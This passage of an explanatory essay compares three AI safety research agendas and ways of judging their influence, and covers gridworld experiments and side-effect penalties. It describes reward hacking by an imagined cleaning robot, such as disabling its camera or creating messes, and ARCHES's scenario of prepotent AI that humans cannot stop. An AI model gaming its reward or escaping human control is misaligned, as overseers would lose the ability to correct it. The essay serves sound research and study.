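# How three research agendas influenced AI safety work: Concrete Problems in AI Safety, ARCHES and Open Problems in Cooperative AI

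## The three documents and what each asked researchers to do

AI safety is research on how to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing harm. Researchers disagree about which harms matter most and what work would reduce them, which is partly why they have written many research agendas, documents that list problems for others to work on. An agenda contains few results of its own, and it succeeds if other researchers take up its problems.

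*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) identified five ways in which learning systems could cause accidents. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (ARCHES; Critch and Krueger, 2020) considered how each of twenty-nine areas of AI research might lower the risk of human extinction. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, December 2020) proposed a new field devoted to helping people and machines cooperate. Judging whether these papers changed what researchers did or only named what they were already doing requires first knowing what the authors asked for.

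All three documents assume some familiarity with machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples or experience instead of following rules written out by engineers. An objective function, a formula that scores how well the system is doing, steers the adjustment. Dario Amodei gave everyday examples in an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*. The score might be the share of words a speech recogniser gets right, or the share of games won by a program that plays the board game Go.

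Reinforcement learning trains a system, usually called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action in an environment and receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it shifts towards the actions that bring the most reward. The rule that assigns the reward is called the reward function. Designers' wishes enter the training only through this rule, so any wish it leaves out has no effect on the training. In 2016 this method had recently produced programs that played video games and Go very well, and engineers were beginning to think about using it for robots and industrial machinery.

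### Accidents, and a robot that cleans offices

Six people wrote *Concrete Problems*: Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané of Google Brain (Google's deep-learning research group at the time), Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley and John Schulman of the research laboratory OpenAI. OpenAI said in its announcement of 21 June 2016, *Concrete AI Safety Problems*, that Google Brain led the work. The paper addressed the many machine-learning researchers who, OpenAI remarked, still wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet.

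Amodei told Conn's programme that neither of the two existing bodies of writing was quite adequate. Machine-learning researchers had studied particular kinds of failure, but in scattered papers that seldom referred to one another. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing from outside the field, had been warning about machines smarter than humans. Amodei found their work thought-provoking but wanted to stay with systems that engineers were building then or would build within a few years. Concrete Problems in AI Safety is half literature review and half agenda, and runs to 21 pages before the acknowledgements and references.

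Amodei and colleagues define an accident as harmful behaviour that the designers did not intend, caused by choosing the wrong objective, taking too little care over the learning process or making some other mistake in building the system. They sort their five problems by where the mistake occurs and illustrate each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

A wrong objective can do damage in two ways. The first is through side effects, which are harmful changes to the surroundings that the reward function does not mention. A robot rewarded for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase if the vase is in the way of the quickest route. The designers could add a penalty for breaking vases, but they would also need penalties for damaging electrical sockets and walls, and no list would be complete. The second is through reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats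 the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. If the designers notice that clean offices use a lot of bleach and reward the robot for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising a system well when its designers know what they want but careful human judgement takes too much time or money to give often. For example, the cleaning robot should throw out a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. It would be useless if it had to ask everybody in the office about every object. In practice, designers fall back on signals that are easy to measure, such as visible dirt, which brings back the danger of side effects and reward hacking.

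Two more problems can remain even when the objective is right, because the system has learned too little or from the wrong data. Safe exploration means learning by trial and error without trying actions that do serious damage. The robot may experiment with mopping strategies, but it should not put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Distributional shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it meets in use. Cleaning methods that work in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor. Concrete Problems in AI Safety treats misplaced confidence as the main worry here. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones, and often assigns high confidence to its wrong transcriptions.

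*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turns the worry about side effects into a research problem. The natural remedy is to have the robot maximise reward minus a penalty for changing its environment. One could measure the change as the distance *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) between the present state of the world, *s*ᵢ, and the state at the start, *s*₀. But a robot under that penalty gains by preventing every change, including changes that other people make. A better measure compares the future that follows from the robot's behaviour with the future that would follow if it did nothing, so the robot isn't penalised for what would have happened anyway. "Nothing" then needs a definition, since a robot that goes limp while carrying a heavy box could cause harm. The result also depends on how one describes the world, since a spinning fan can count as either a constant part of the room or something that is always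 changing.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety proposed an experiment on side effects but did not solve the problem. Researchers would build a toy world in which an agent has to move a block with many vases in the way. They would rearrange the vases every round so that the agent cannot memorise their positions, and test whether it learns to avoid breaking the vases without being explicitly told to.

Concrete Problems in AI Safety ends its discussion of each of the five problems with a proposal of this kind. For reward hacking, it proposes simulated worlds in which an agent can distort its own perception and so appear to succeed. For oversight, it suggests showing the agent its reward in a random 10% of rounds of a simple balancing task, checking whether it learns nearly as fast as with full information, and then moving on to Atari games. For safe exploration, it proposes a collection of toy environments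 with varied but foreseeable catastrophes, and for distributional shift, a speech recogniser whose stated confidence stays accurate on noisy or accented speech. Most of this needed only a simulator and a modest amount of computing, so a graduate student in 2016 could do it.

Amodei and colleagues deliberately left out superintelligence because they thought accidents could be discussed usefully without extreme scenarios, and that such scenarios tend to lead to imprecise speculation. They also acknowledged that the five problems differed widely in how much earlier research existed. Safe exploration already had a sizable literature, while side effects and reward hacking had little, and the section on oversight draws heavily on an essay that Christiano had already posted online. A later rise in papers on safe exploration is therefore weaker evidence of the document's influence than a rise in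 papers on side effects would be.

### Extinction, prepotence and delegation

ARCHES is about existential safety, by which Critch and Krueger mean preventing AI from causing human extinction. Critch was a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at UC Berkeley, and Krueger was at Mila, the AI institute in Montréal. They knew of no earlier technical agenda that discussed the risk openly and at length. Their text runs to about 105 pages before the references. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in the risk and wanted to know what technical work might follow from it, and they did not try to persuade anyone that extinction was likely.

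Bostrom had based the case for concern on superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. Critch and Krueger thought an AI system could be dangerous without meeting that standard, so they used the concept of prepotence instead. An AI system is *prepotent* if deploying it would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if humans could not stop or reverse the transformation even if everyone alive agreed to. CHAI's notice *Andrew Critch and David Krueger publish “AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety”* (2020) describes prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to arrive before it.

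ARCHES names three abilities that might each be enough to make an AI system unstoppable by humanity: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than people can respond, and manipulating whole nations. As an example of the danger of copying, a virus can kill an animal without being cleverer than it in any sense, because the virus only has to get past the immune system.

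ARCHES argues that humans probably could not survive a prepotent system that nobody had taken care to make safe. People need particular temperatures, air, water and food, whereas machines can run on the sea floor or on Mars, so most large changes to the Earth would make it unlivable for humans. The weak point is the comparison of such a system to an arbitrarily generated planet, because engineers do not choose designs at random. Critch and Krueger recognize this and concede that the risk depends on how much coordinated effort goes into safety, but they do not say how much would be enough.

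The rest of the document is built on delegation, in which humans hand tasks to AI systems. There are four cases, depending on whether there is one human party or many and one system or many, with the humans always counted first. A person with one digital assistant is single/single delegation, and the same person running a fleet of systems is single/multi. A committee governing one powerful system is multi/single, and rival firms each running trading programs in the same market are multi/multi. An institution can count as a single party if it is organised well enough to give unified instructions.

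ARCHES argues that most technical work on catastrophic risk had dealt with the single/single case, and that this focus could mislead. Once somebody can delegate reliably to a powerful system, others will want a share in controlling it, its makers will want to sell copies, and competitors will imitate it. The single/single case then becomes multi/multi, perhaps before anyone understands how the systems interact. Progress on making one system obey one person could hasten this shift by making wide deployment more attractive.

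ARCHES acknowledges that people may manage these interactions by ordinary political means, as they did when they banned ozone-destroying chemicals under the Montreal Protocol. Its counterexample is the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010, which arose from competing trading algorithms. ARCHES leaves open which precedent is the better guide but says it would be wise to prepare. Of its twenty-nine research directions, twelve concern single/single delegation, eight single/multi, five multi/single and four multi/multi, so more than half go beyond the single/single case that other agendas had concentrated on.

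Within the four cases, ARCHES sorts research by three human abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do, instruction is telling it what to do, and control is keeping or regaining command of the situation when the other two fail. The paper gives the example of Alice, a chief executive, and her employee Bob. Alice needs some idea of how Bob works, a way to tell him what she wants, and the ability to cancel his building pass.

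For each direction, ARCHES gives an analogy from human society, a scenario in which the research could reduce the risk of extinction, a passage on "actionability" that points to existing work and possible next steps, and a discussion of side effects, the harm that the research itself might do. For example, researchers working on direction 26, "capacity oversight criteria", would identify what resources a research group would need to build a prepotent system, and what resources would be enough, so that outsiders know whom to inspect.

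The analogy comes from American farming, where some regulations apply only above a certain level of production, land area or fuel storage. Regulators could treat large amounts of data, bandwidth or processing power the same way. In the scenario, society has to distinguish between computing that is obviously safe, computing that calls for the developer's own precautions, computing that needs outside regulation, and computing that nobody should do. Critch and Krueger suggest starting the research by measuring how processing speed, memory and parallel computing translate into the ability to beat humans or other programs at games. They hope that, much later, a theory might predict which of two systems would dominate without anyone running the contest.

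The research could also be dangerous because experiments on dominance might produce systems with a general tendency to dominate, and malicious groups would learn from a published threshold what to acquire. Many developers might also settle just below the threshold. Governments have since written computing thresholds into AI rules, but this alone does not show that they took the idea from ARCHES.

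Direction 26 leaves a researcher with much to work out. Other directions are more specific, such as the last one, which names a particular problem in the theory of programs that can read each other's code. Some directions conflict. Direction 21 is about keeping a committee's deliberations private from the AI system it oversees, while Direction 22 is about getting the system to model those deliberations. Critch and Krueger acknowledge this conflict and decline to rank the directions, so readers have to decide for themselves where to begin.

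### Cooperation, and cars that share a road

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* has eight authors. Allan Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The other seven worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and one of them, Kate Larson, was also at the University of Waterloo. Their first draft dates from August 2019, and they prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It runs to 33 pages before the appendix and references. A foundation for cooperative AI followed.

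Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. A lot of such research already existed in game theory, multi-agent systems and other fields. They describe the new field as a bet that these researchers, together with biologists, economists and political scientists, would have productive conversations that were not otherwise happening. Their paper therefore addressed a wider audience than the other two and asked for something less specific.

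Open Problems in Cooperative AI objected that the celebrated successes of game-playing AI came mostly in contests such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and cooperation is impossible. Life consists mainly of mixed-motive settings, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. To check their impression, the authors sorted multi-agent papers into groups by keyword and counted how often each group cited the others. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning directed roughly 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. The authors call the keyword sorting a rough proxy, but the gap is wide.

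Open Problems in Cooperative AI divides its agenda into four parts, one for each ability that cooperation may require, and illustrates them with self-driving cars. *Understanding* covers what a car needs to predict about others, such as whether a pedestrian hurrying along while looking at a phone has noticed it. *Communication* includes reading a police officer's wave or warning the cars behind about debris on the road. *Commitment* matters when one car will make room for another only if the other is sure to move on rather than stay in the lane. *Institutions* are the shared rules, conventions and systems that shape how people drive, such as which side of the road they use, a congestion charge, or a navigation app that finds routes better for everybody than those the drivers would choose separately.

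Two simple games show why the ability to communicate cannot replace the ability to commit. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each get 1 if both hunt the stag and 0 if both hunt hares, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Communication is enough here, because a hunter who says "stag" and is believed does best by hunting the stag. In Chicken, two drivers approach each other. If both swerve, each gets 1; if both drive straight, each gets 0; and if only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. Communication alone is not enough in this game, because both drivers have reason to say they won't swerve, so neither has to believe the other. But if one driver can make that announcement binding, the other will swerve, because swerving then gets 0.5 and driving straight gets 0.

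The last part of the document covers possible harms. Better cooperation within a group can hurt people outside it. For example, cryptocurrencies and reputation systems on hidden websites help criminals cooperate, and pricing algorithms may learn to collude against customers without communicating with each other. The same abilities also help with coercion, because understanding people reveals where they are vulnerable, and a device that makes promises credible also makes threats credible.

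Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability do more good than harm. They argue, among other things, that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone makes them, while gains in cooperative skill add up. They admit that this argument works best for coercion that only redistributes wealth. Their argument about destructive capabilities is much less reassuring, because it relies on deterrence, as with nuclear weapons. The hypothesis also depends heavily on the gains being widely shared, which a research agenda cannot guarantee.

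### How the documents connect

In the *ARCHES* section on related agendas, Critch and Krueger observe that *Concrete Problems* does not directly address systems that serve several parties or the modelling of human thinking. *Concrete Problems* deals mostly with accidents, while *ARCHES* also considers people who deploy destructive AI on purpose and social conditions, such as a race between developers, that encourage recklessness. Critch and Krueger note that *Concrete Problems* does not directly discuss existential risk, but they agree with Amodei and colleagues that one can discuss accidents without doing so.

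Dafoe and colleagues treat *Concrete Problems* more as a model. *Open Problems* lists safety, fairness, interpretability and robustness as research programmes that steer AI towards a socially useful goal, cites *Concrete Problems* as an example of the safety work, and recommends adding cooperation to the list. A footnote mentions ARCHES as a recent agenda from the safety community that partly emphasises cooperation. ARCHES and *Open Problems* overlap considerably. *Open Problems* calls the relation between a person and that person's own AI system a "vertical" problem, and leaves most of it to research on alignment, the effort to make a system's behaviour match what its users want. It focuses on the "horizontal" problem between parties whose interests all count, which is close to what Critch and Krueger study under multi/multi delegation. But the first draft of *Open Problems* predates the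 release of ARCHES by about nine months, so the similarity is poor evidence that the published ARCHES inspired it.

The ideas more likely passed between people who were already talking to each other. Krueger had given detailed comments on *Concrete Problems* four years before ARCHES. Critch thanks Christiano for long conversations about existential risk and Dafoe for editorial feedback, and Dafoe and colleagues thank Critch. The philosopher Toby Ord appears in all three sets of acknowledgements. Because the circle was so small, a citation from one document to another may reflect a much earlier conversation.

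| | *Concrete Problems* | ARCHES | *Open Problems* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Amodei and colleagues: six, from Google Brain, Stanford, UC Berkeley and OpenAI | Critch and Krueger: two, from CHAI and Mila | Dafoe and colleagues: eight, from Oxford, DeepMind and Waterloo |
| Audience | Machine-learning researchers | AI researchers with some interest in existential safety | AI researchers, and scientists elsewhere who study cooperation |
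| Length of main text | 21 pages | About 105 pages | 33 pages |
| Number of problems | 5 | 29 | 4 broad abilities, with many unnumbered questions |
| Experiments proposed | Yes, for every problem | Suggested next steps, of varying precision | No fixed set; a call for new training environments |

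## How to tell influence from citation

Citations are the easiest sign of influence to count. In August 2025, Google Scholar listed 3,661 works that cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, or about 400 a year since Amodei and colleagues posted it on 21 June 2016.

Citations per year are a fairer measure than total citations, because *Concrete Problems* came out years before the other two papers. Critch and Krueger posted ARCHES on 30 May 2020, and Dafoe and colleagues posted *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* on 15 December that year. If researchers had cited all three equally often, at 400 times a year, ARCHES would have had about 2,100 citations by August 2025 and *Open Problems* about 1,900. Both totals would be far below the 3,661 for *Concrete Problems*, but only because the papers are newer.

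*Concrete Problems* has 3,661 citations, about 110 times the average for an article on AI safety. That average is 33, compared with 16 for AI articles as a whole, according to *The state of global AI safety research* by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. The comparison is rough because ETO uses its own dataset, and databases differ considerably in what they include. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases. They found that Google Scholar includes many works of varying quality, some of them not reviewed, while Web of Science has far fewer on this subject and Scopus lies in between. All three agendas circulated as preprints, papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review, so a database built around journals is a poor place to look for them.

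### Why a high count can mislead

Researchers cite a paper for many reasons besides having used it, such as to show that they know the field or respect a colleague. For example, three later studies of AI safety research cite *Concrete Problems*, but none of them runs the kind of experiment it proposed.

Juric and colleagues list *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* among the general surveys of the field, and cite it again for the point that a system learning in the real world must not make catastrophic mistakes. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, cite it when they say that earlier writers often separated near-term problems from long-term ones. They also used it as one of eleven "seed" papers, from which they followed references to find more papers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit it with turning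 philosophers' worries into a technical programme, and drew search terms from surveys that cover its five problems. Each study adds one to the paper's citation count. The paper also changed how the last two teams searched, which affected how they drew the boundaries of AI safety but not anybody's attempt to make a system safer.

People sometimes cite a work only as shorthand for a single idea. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) suspect that many people who cite *Mind Children*, a 1988 book by the roboticist Hans Moravec, only want to mention Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract thought is easy for computers while perception and movement are hard, and that the reverse is true for people. People could cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in the same way, just to mention one of the five problems it gives memorable names to.

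Well-known institutions attract citations too. In ETO's *AI safety*, a set of tables covering 2019 to 2024, articles with at least one American author average 48.1 citations. The average is 71.1 for articles with an author from Stanford, 84.4 for UC Berkeley and 99.7 for Microsoft, but 27.5 for the Technical University of Munich. We can't tell from these averages whether better work or more famous names explain the differences. Under either explanation, a high count for *Concrete Problems* would be unsurprising, given where its authors worked.

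Citation counts also rise because the field is growing. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. If reference lists stayed the same length, a paper with a constant share of the field's citations would have collected about four times as many in 2022 as in 2017. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the number of safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose more than a hundredfold from 2019 to 2026. That multiple is so large partly because the count started at only nine papers, but safety papers' share of all accepted papers also rose more than 25-fold. A 2016 paper that researchers still mention in their introductions gains citations from this growth even if nobody works on the problems it poses.

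### Where *Concrete Problems* sits on a map of research

Toner and Acharya wanted to find out who was doing safety research and what earlier work those researchers built on. They worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research institute at Georgetown that maintains a "Map of Science". To make the map, CSET sorts a very large collection of publications into clusters according to which papers cite which, so papers in one cluster tend to draw on each other, whatever their authors call the subject.

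Toner and Acharya looked for work on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Robustness research deals with systems that usually perform well but fail under attack or in unfamiliar conditions. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained system. In reward learning, a system uses people's behaviour or feedback to infer what they want, so nobody has to write the whole reward function by hand.

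They took keywords from three overviews of AI safety and the papers those overviews cited. Then they selected the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers in each cluster and removed the clusters about other topics, such as spelling correction or electronic health records, which left 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers from each remaining cluster and estimated what share of its papers was relevant to safety, with a margin of error of ten percentage points. They kept the clusters that reached 40%.

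Eight clusters passed, containing 15,197 papers: 6,154 in robustness, 5,004 in interpretability and 4,039 in reward learning. The choice of 40% as the cut-off made little difference, because the five rejected clusters all scored 28% or lower and the eight accepted ones all scored 56% or higher. The 56% is for a reward-learning cluster that Toner and Acharya list at 81% in another table. The relevance judgements are also less certain than the exact percentages make them look. For example, Toner and Acharya call their decision to include robots that imitate human demonstrations borderline.

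*Concrete Problems* was in none of the eight. It was the second most cited item in a separate cluster of 1,268 papers and books about the risks and future of AI. The most cited was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular 2005 book that forecast that machine intelligence would overtake human intelligence within a few decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Moravec's *Mind Children* came next. Toner and Acharya judged about 41% of this cluster relevant to AI safety. They covered it in an appendix instead of the main analysis because fewer than half of its papers were AI research.

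This grouping is surprising, because *Concrete Problems* deliberately avoided superintelligence and was written for engineers. The works that technical researchers cited most were also older than *Concrete Problems*. In the robustness clusters, they were two papers from 2014 and 2015 on adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered to make a system fail, such as a photograph of a school bus that an image classifier confidently labels an ostrich. The leading interpretability paper dates from 2014, and the top three in reward learning date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. So the map gives no sign that *Concrete Problems* founded any of the three technical areas, and some reason to think that many of its readers were interested in AI risk as a general subject.

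The paper's position on the map does not show that technical researchers ignored it, because the map places each publication in only one cluster, even if it has readers in several areas. Hundreds of robustness papers could cite *Concrete Problems* without moving it next to them. To settle the question, one would have to count how many of the 15,197 papers cite it, and Toner and Acharya do not report that number.

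The keywords also suit some of the five problems better than others. The list included "safe exploration" but not "side effects", "reward hacking" or "scalable oversight", although it had some neighbouring terms. Toner and Acharya deliberately left out "distributional shift" because researchers throughout machine learning use the phrase. A small line of work on side effects could easily have been scattered among clusters that the search missed. Toner and Acharya similarly note that reward-learning papers might sit inside a large cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning. They also used a version of the map from before August 2021, which is too early for a fair test of the two agendas from 2020.

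### Growth with several possible causes

The number of papers on AI safety rose sharply around the time *Concrete Problems* appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that the paper caused the rise. Juric and colleagues counted publications up to the end of 2019 and found a significant increase from 2015 onwards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found growth from 2016.

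Toner and Acharya's robustness clusters also started to grow slowly in about 2015, before Concrete Problems in AI Safety came out in June 2016, and took off in about 2017. Most of the robustness papers were about adversarial examples, which two papers had introduced shortly before the growth began. That is a simpler explanation for the growth than the agenda's influence, although the 2017 take-off alone would fit with the agenda having prompted the work. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh assume that the spread of deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent AI, accounts for part of the growth they saw. Law may also have contributed. The European Union came a close second to the United States in interpretability, and Toner and Acharya suggest that the data-protection law it adopted in 2016 could be one reason, because some lawyers read it as giving people a right to an explanation of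 automated decisions.

A better test is which topics grew. If *Concrete Problems* had been the main cause of the growth, we would expect its five problems to lead, but up to 2019 they did not. Juric and colleagues searched separately for three of them (reward hacking, safe exploration and distributional shift) and classed all three as low-volume topics, though safe exploration was growing strongly. Interpretability, which isn't one of the five, contributed most to the growth.

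The later review is harder to interpret. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they reviewed by the risk each one addressed. Of the eight categories, "noise and outliers" was the most common. "Undesirable behaviour", which includes systems that bypass their own reward signal, was the rarest, and changing data distributions was the second rarest. But one of the influential papers they list under noise and outliers is about detecting inputs unlike the training data, which Amodei and colleagues would have counted as distributional shift. Distributional shift may therefore have received more attention than the number of papers under changing data distributions suggests.

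The review is also a weak test of the influence of *Concrete Problems* because that paper was one of the eleven seeds used to find candidates. Database searches produced 2,666 papers, and following references from the seeds produced another 117, so papers connected to *Concrete Problems* had a better chance of being found.

### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship instead of citations, which they considered noisy and an imperfect sign of how readers receive a work. Writing a paper together shows that two people have exchanged ideas, which a citation alone does not.

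One study examined how much researchers in AI safety work with researchers in AI ethics, who concentrate on present harms such as biased decisions. It collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then filtered them with keywords and a language model, in that order, which left 6,442. The network of authors included only the 4,564 people with at least two of those papers, and 83.1% of the collaborations in it were between authors in the same category.

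The divide is real but less complete than that figure implies. Just over half of the authors in the network had a record that matched keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also stress that a few well-connected people hold the two communities together, and report that the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking safety to ethics. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others. Their evidence on the distance between the communities is stronger. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

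Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that their study doesn't measure who reads whom. A researcher in ethics may know *Concrete Problems* well without ever writing a paper with anyone in safety. For tracing how an agenda spreads, the study is useful mainly as a warning that citations can mislead. If people work mostly within their own circle, an agenda can shape a good deal of research through shared projects and conversations that no citation records. Citations from outside the circle may reflect little more than the agenda's reputation.

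### Four tests of uptake

Citation totals and maps don't show what caused later work, so one has to examine how particular pieces of work came about. Four questions help, and each has a weakness.

**Did the work exist before the document?** If it did, the document announced the work and did not cause it. On the day *Concrete Problems* appeared, OpenAI said that some of the paper's problems were already being built into Gym, the company's collection of practice environments for reinforcement learning. Publication cannot have prompted that work, but the months of writing might have, since some of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. The date a draft began to circulate therefore matters more than the publication date. The most cited paper in Toner and Acharya's interpretability clusters is two years older than *Concrete Problems*, which counts against Roytburg and Miller's claim that interpretability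 emerged from its agenda.

One sign of influence is that a work uses the document's problem or method. A team that builds the room full of vases proposed in *Concrete Problems* and trains an agent in it has clearly used the paper, while a team that cites it in an opening paragraph and then studies something else has not. Many papers fall between these cases because they study a matching topic, and the match has to be fairly specific to be strong evidence of influence. Toner and Acharya found that much of the research on reward learning had motives unrelated to safety, such as making robots more responsive to their users. Those papers would fit a section of *Concrete Problems* quite well even if the researchers had never heard of it.

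A sentence such as "we take up the problem posed in Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is stronger evidence of influence than a bare citation, because it states where the work came from. It is strongest when it comes from people with no connection to the agenda. People who wrote an agenda have an interest in presenting their later work as part of a plan, and their friends may credit the agenda to be polite. The lack of such a sentence is only weak evidence against influence, since people forget where they picked up an idea, particularly if they heard it in conversation before it was published.

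**Was money or an organisation tied to the document?** Grants, foundations and jobs leave dated records, and they can sustain research long after the initial enthusiasm fades. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Dafoe worked, states that the paper by Dafoe and colleagues resulted in a $15 million foundation to support work on its problems. A citation count would not show such a direct link. However, a donor may have decided to give before the paper came out and used it to explain the gift, and grantees may not work on the agenda's questions.

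An agenda has most clearly influenced a piece of work when the work began after the agenda circulated, takes up a problem or method specific to it, and comes from outsiders who credit it. Funding strengthens the case but isn't essential. If the work was already under way, the agenda can at most have sped it up or brought others to it. A citation alone shows only that the researchers knew of the agenda.

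Even if a case passes every test, somebody might soon have done the same work without the agenda. This is more likely for safe exploration, which already had a sizable literature, than for side effects.

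## Small experiments on side effects, safe exploration and distributional shift

Any influence *Concrete Problems* had on new work should be easiest to see in research on side effects, which had been studied less than safe exploration or distributional shift. *Concrete Problems* called safe exploration "arguably the most studied" of its problems, and statisticians and econometricians had long worked on distributional shift.

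### A first set of test worlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, came close to providing the suite of varied hazards that the 2016 paper had proposed. It presents nine tiny worlds that illustrate eight safety problems. Each world is a grid of at most ten by ten squares, in which an agent moves one square at a time.

In each world, the agent trains on a visible reward, while a hidden "performance function" measures how well it does what the designers really want. In the side-effects world, the agent gains 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step, and a box blocks its way. The quickest route pushes the box into a corner, where the agent can't get it out. A slightly longer route pushes the box sideways, so the agent can still push it back. The performance function subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner, but the visible reward doesn't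 depend on where the box ends up.

In five of the worlds, including this one, the two scores differ. In the other four they are the same, and the difficulty is earning the reward under bad conditions. The safe-exploration world is an island where a robot breaks if it enters the water and is told its distance from the water at every step. In the distributional-shift world, a bridge crosses a lake of lava and moves by one square after training.

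Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps in each world. Both learned to push the box into the corner and to cross the island, but they stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning to cross. After the bridge moved, Rainbow's average score was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava or kept bumping into the same wall until time ran out.

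Leike and colleagues expected the two algorithms to fail with the box, and we learn little about the algorithms from that failure because neither could discover the hidden score. The lava result is more informative, since there the visible reward already covered everything the designers wanted. The suite was mainly useful as a fixed test on which other researchers could try better methods.

Leike and colleagues also named a source for most of their problems. They credited side effects to *Concrete Problems*, safe exploration to a 2014 survey, distributional shift to a 2009 book, and reward hacking to a post that Amodei had written with Jack Clark. This pattern would fit the idea that the agenda mattered most where little work existed. But three members of the team, Victoria Krakovna, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, had given detailed comments on *Concrete Problems* before it came out in 2016,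 so they may already have been interested in side effects.

### Putting a price on a broken vase

The same three then worked on a solution. *Concrete Problems* had left open two parts of its proposed penalty: what to compare the environment with, and how to measure the change. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated these as two separate choices. At each step the agent receives

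*r* − *β* · *d*(*s*; *s*′),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the present state of the world, *s*′ is the baseline state and *β* sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Earlier work on safe exploration had often asked whether the agent could still get back to where it started. As a penalty this is all or nothing, so breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead measures how much of the world the agent has cut off:

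*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σₓ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0).

Here |*S*| is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, *R*(*s*; *x*) is 1 if the agent can get from state *s* to state *x* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version also accounts for how long it would take to get there.

Suppose a robot can stand in four places in a room with one vase, which is either whole or broken, making eight possible states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all eight, because it can still break the vase later. After it breaks the vase, it can reach only four, so the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. The robot earns 1 for reaching the door. The short route breaks the vase, and the detour around it loses 0.2 for the extra time. If the penalty's weight *β* is 1, the short route is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the detour is worth 0.8, so the robot does better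 by going around. If *β* is 0.2, the short route is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the robot does better by breaking the vase.

With two vases there are sixteen states. Breaking the first vase makes eight of them unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty, and breaking the second makes four more unreachable and adds 0.25. The penalty grows with the damage, but each vase adds half as much as the one before, and the tenth adds less than 0.001. A robot that has already broken several vases therefore has little reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value, with the weights perhaps learned from human feedback. That might help, but it would require some of the human effort that a general penalty was supposed to save.

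Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, counted goals instead of states. Besides its real task, the agent has a set of auxiliary reward functions, and it learns how well it could do on each. Write *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) for the most reward of kind *i* that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s*, and ∅ for doing nothing. Then

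penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent trains on

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*),

where scale(*s*) is the sum of the *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and *λ* plays the part of *β*.

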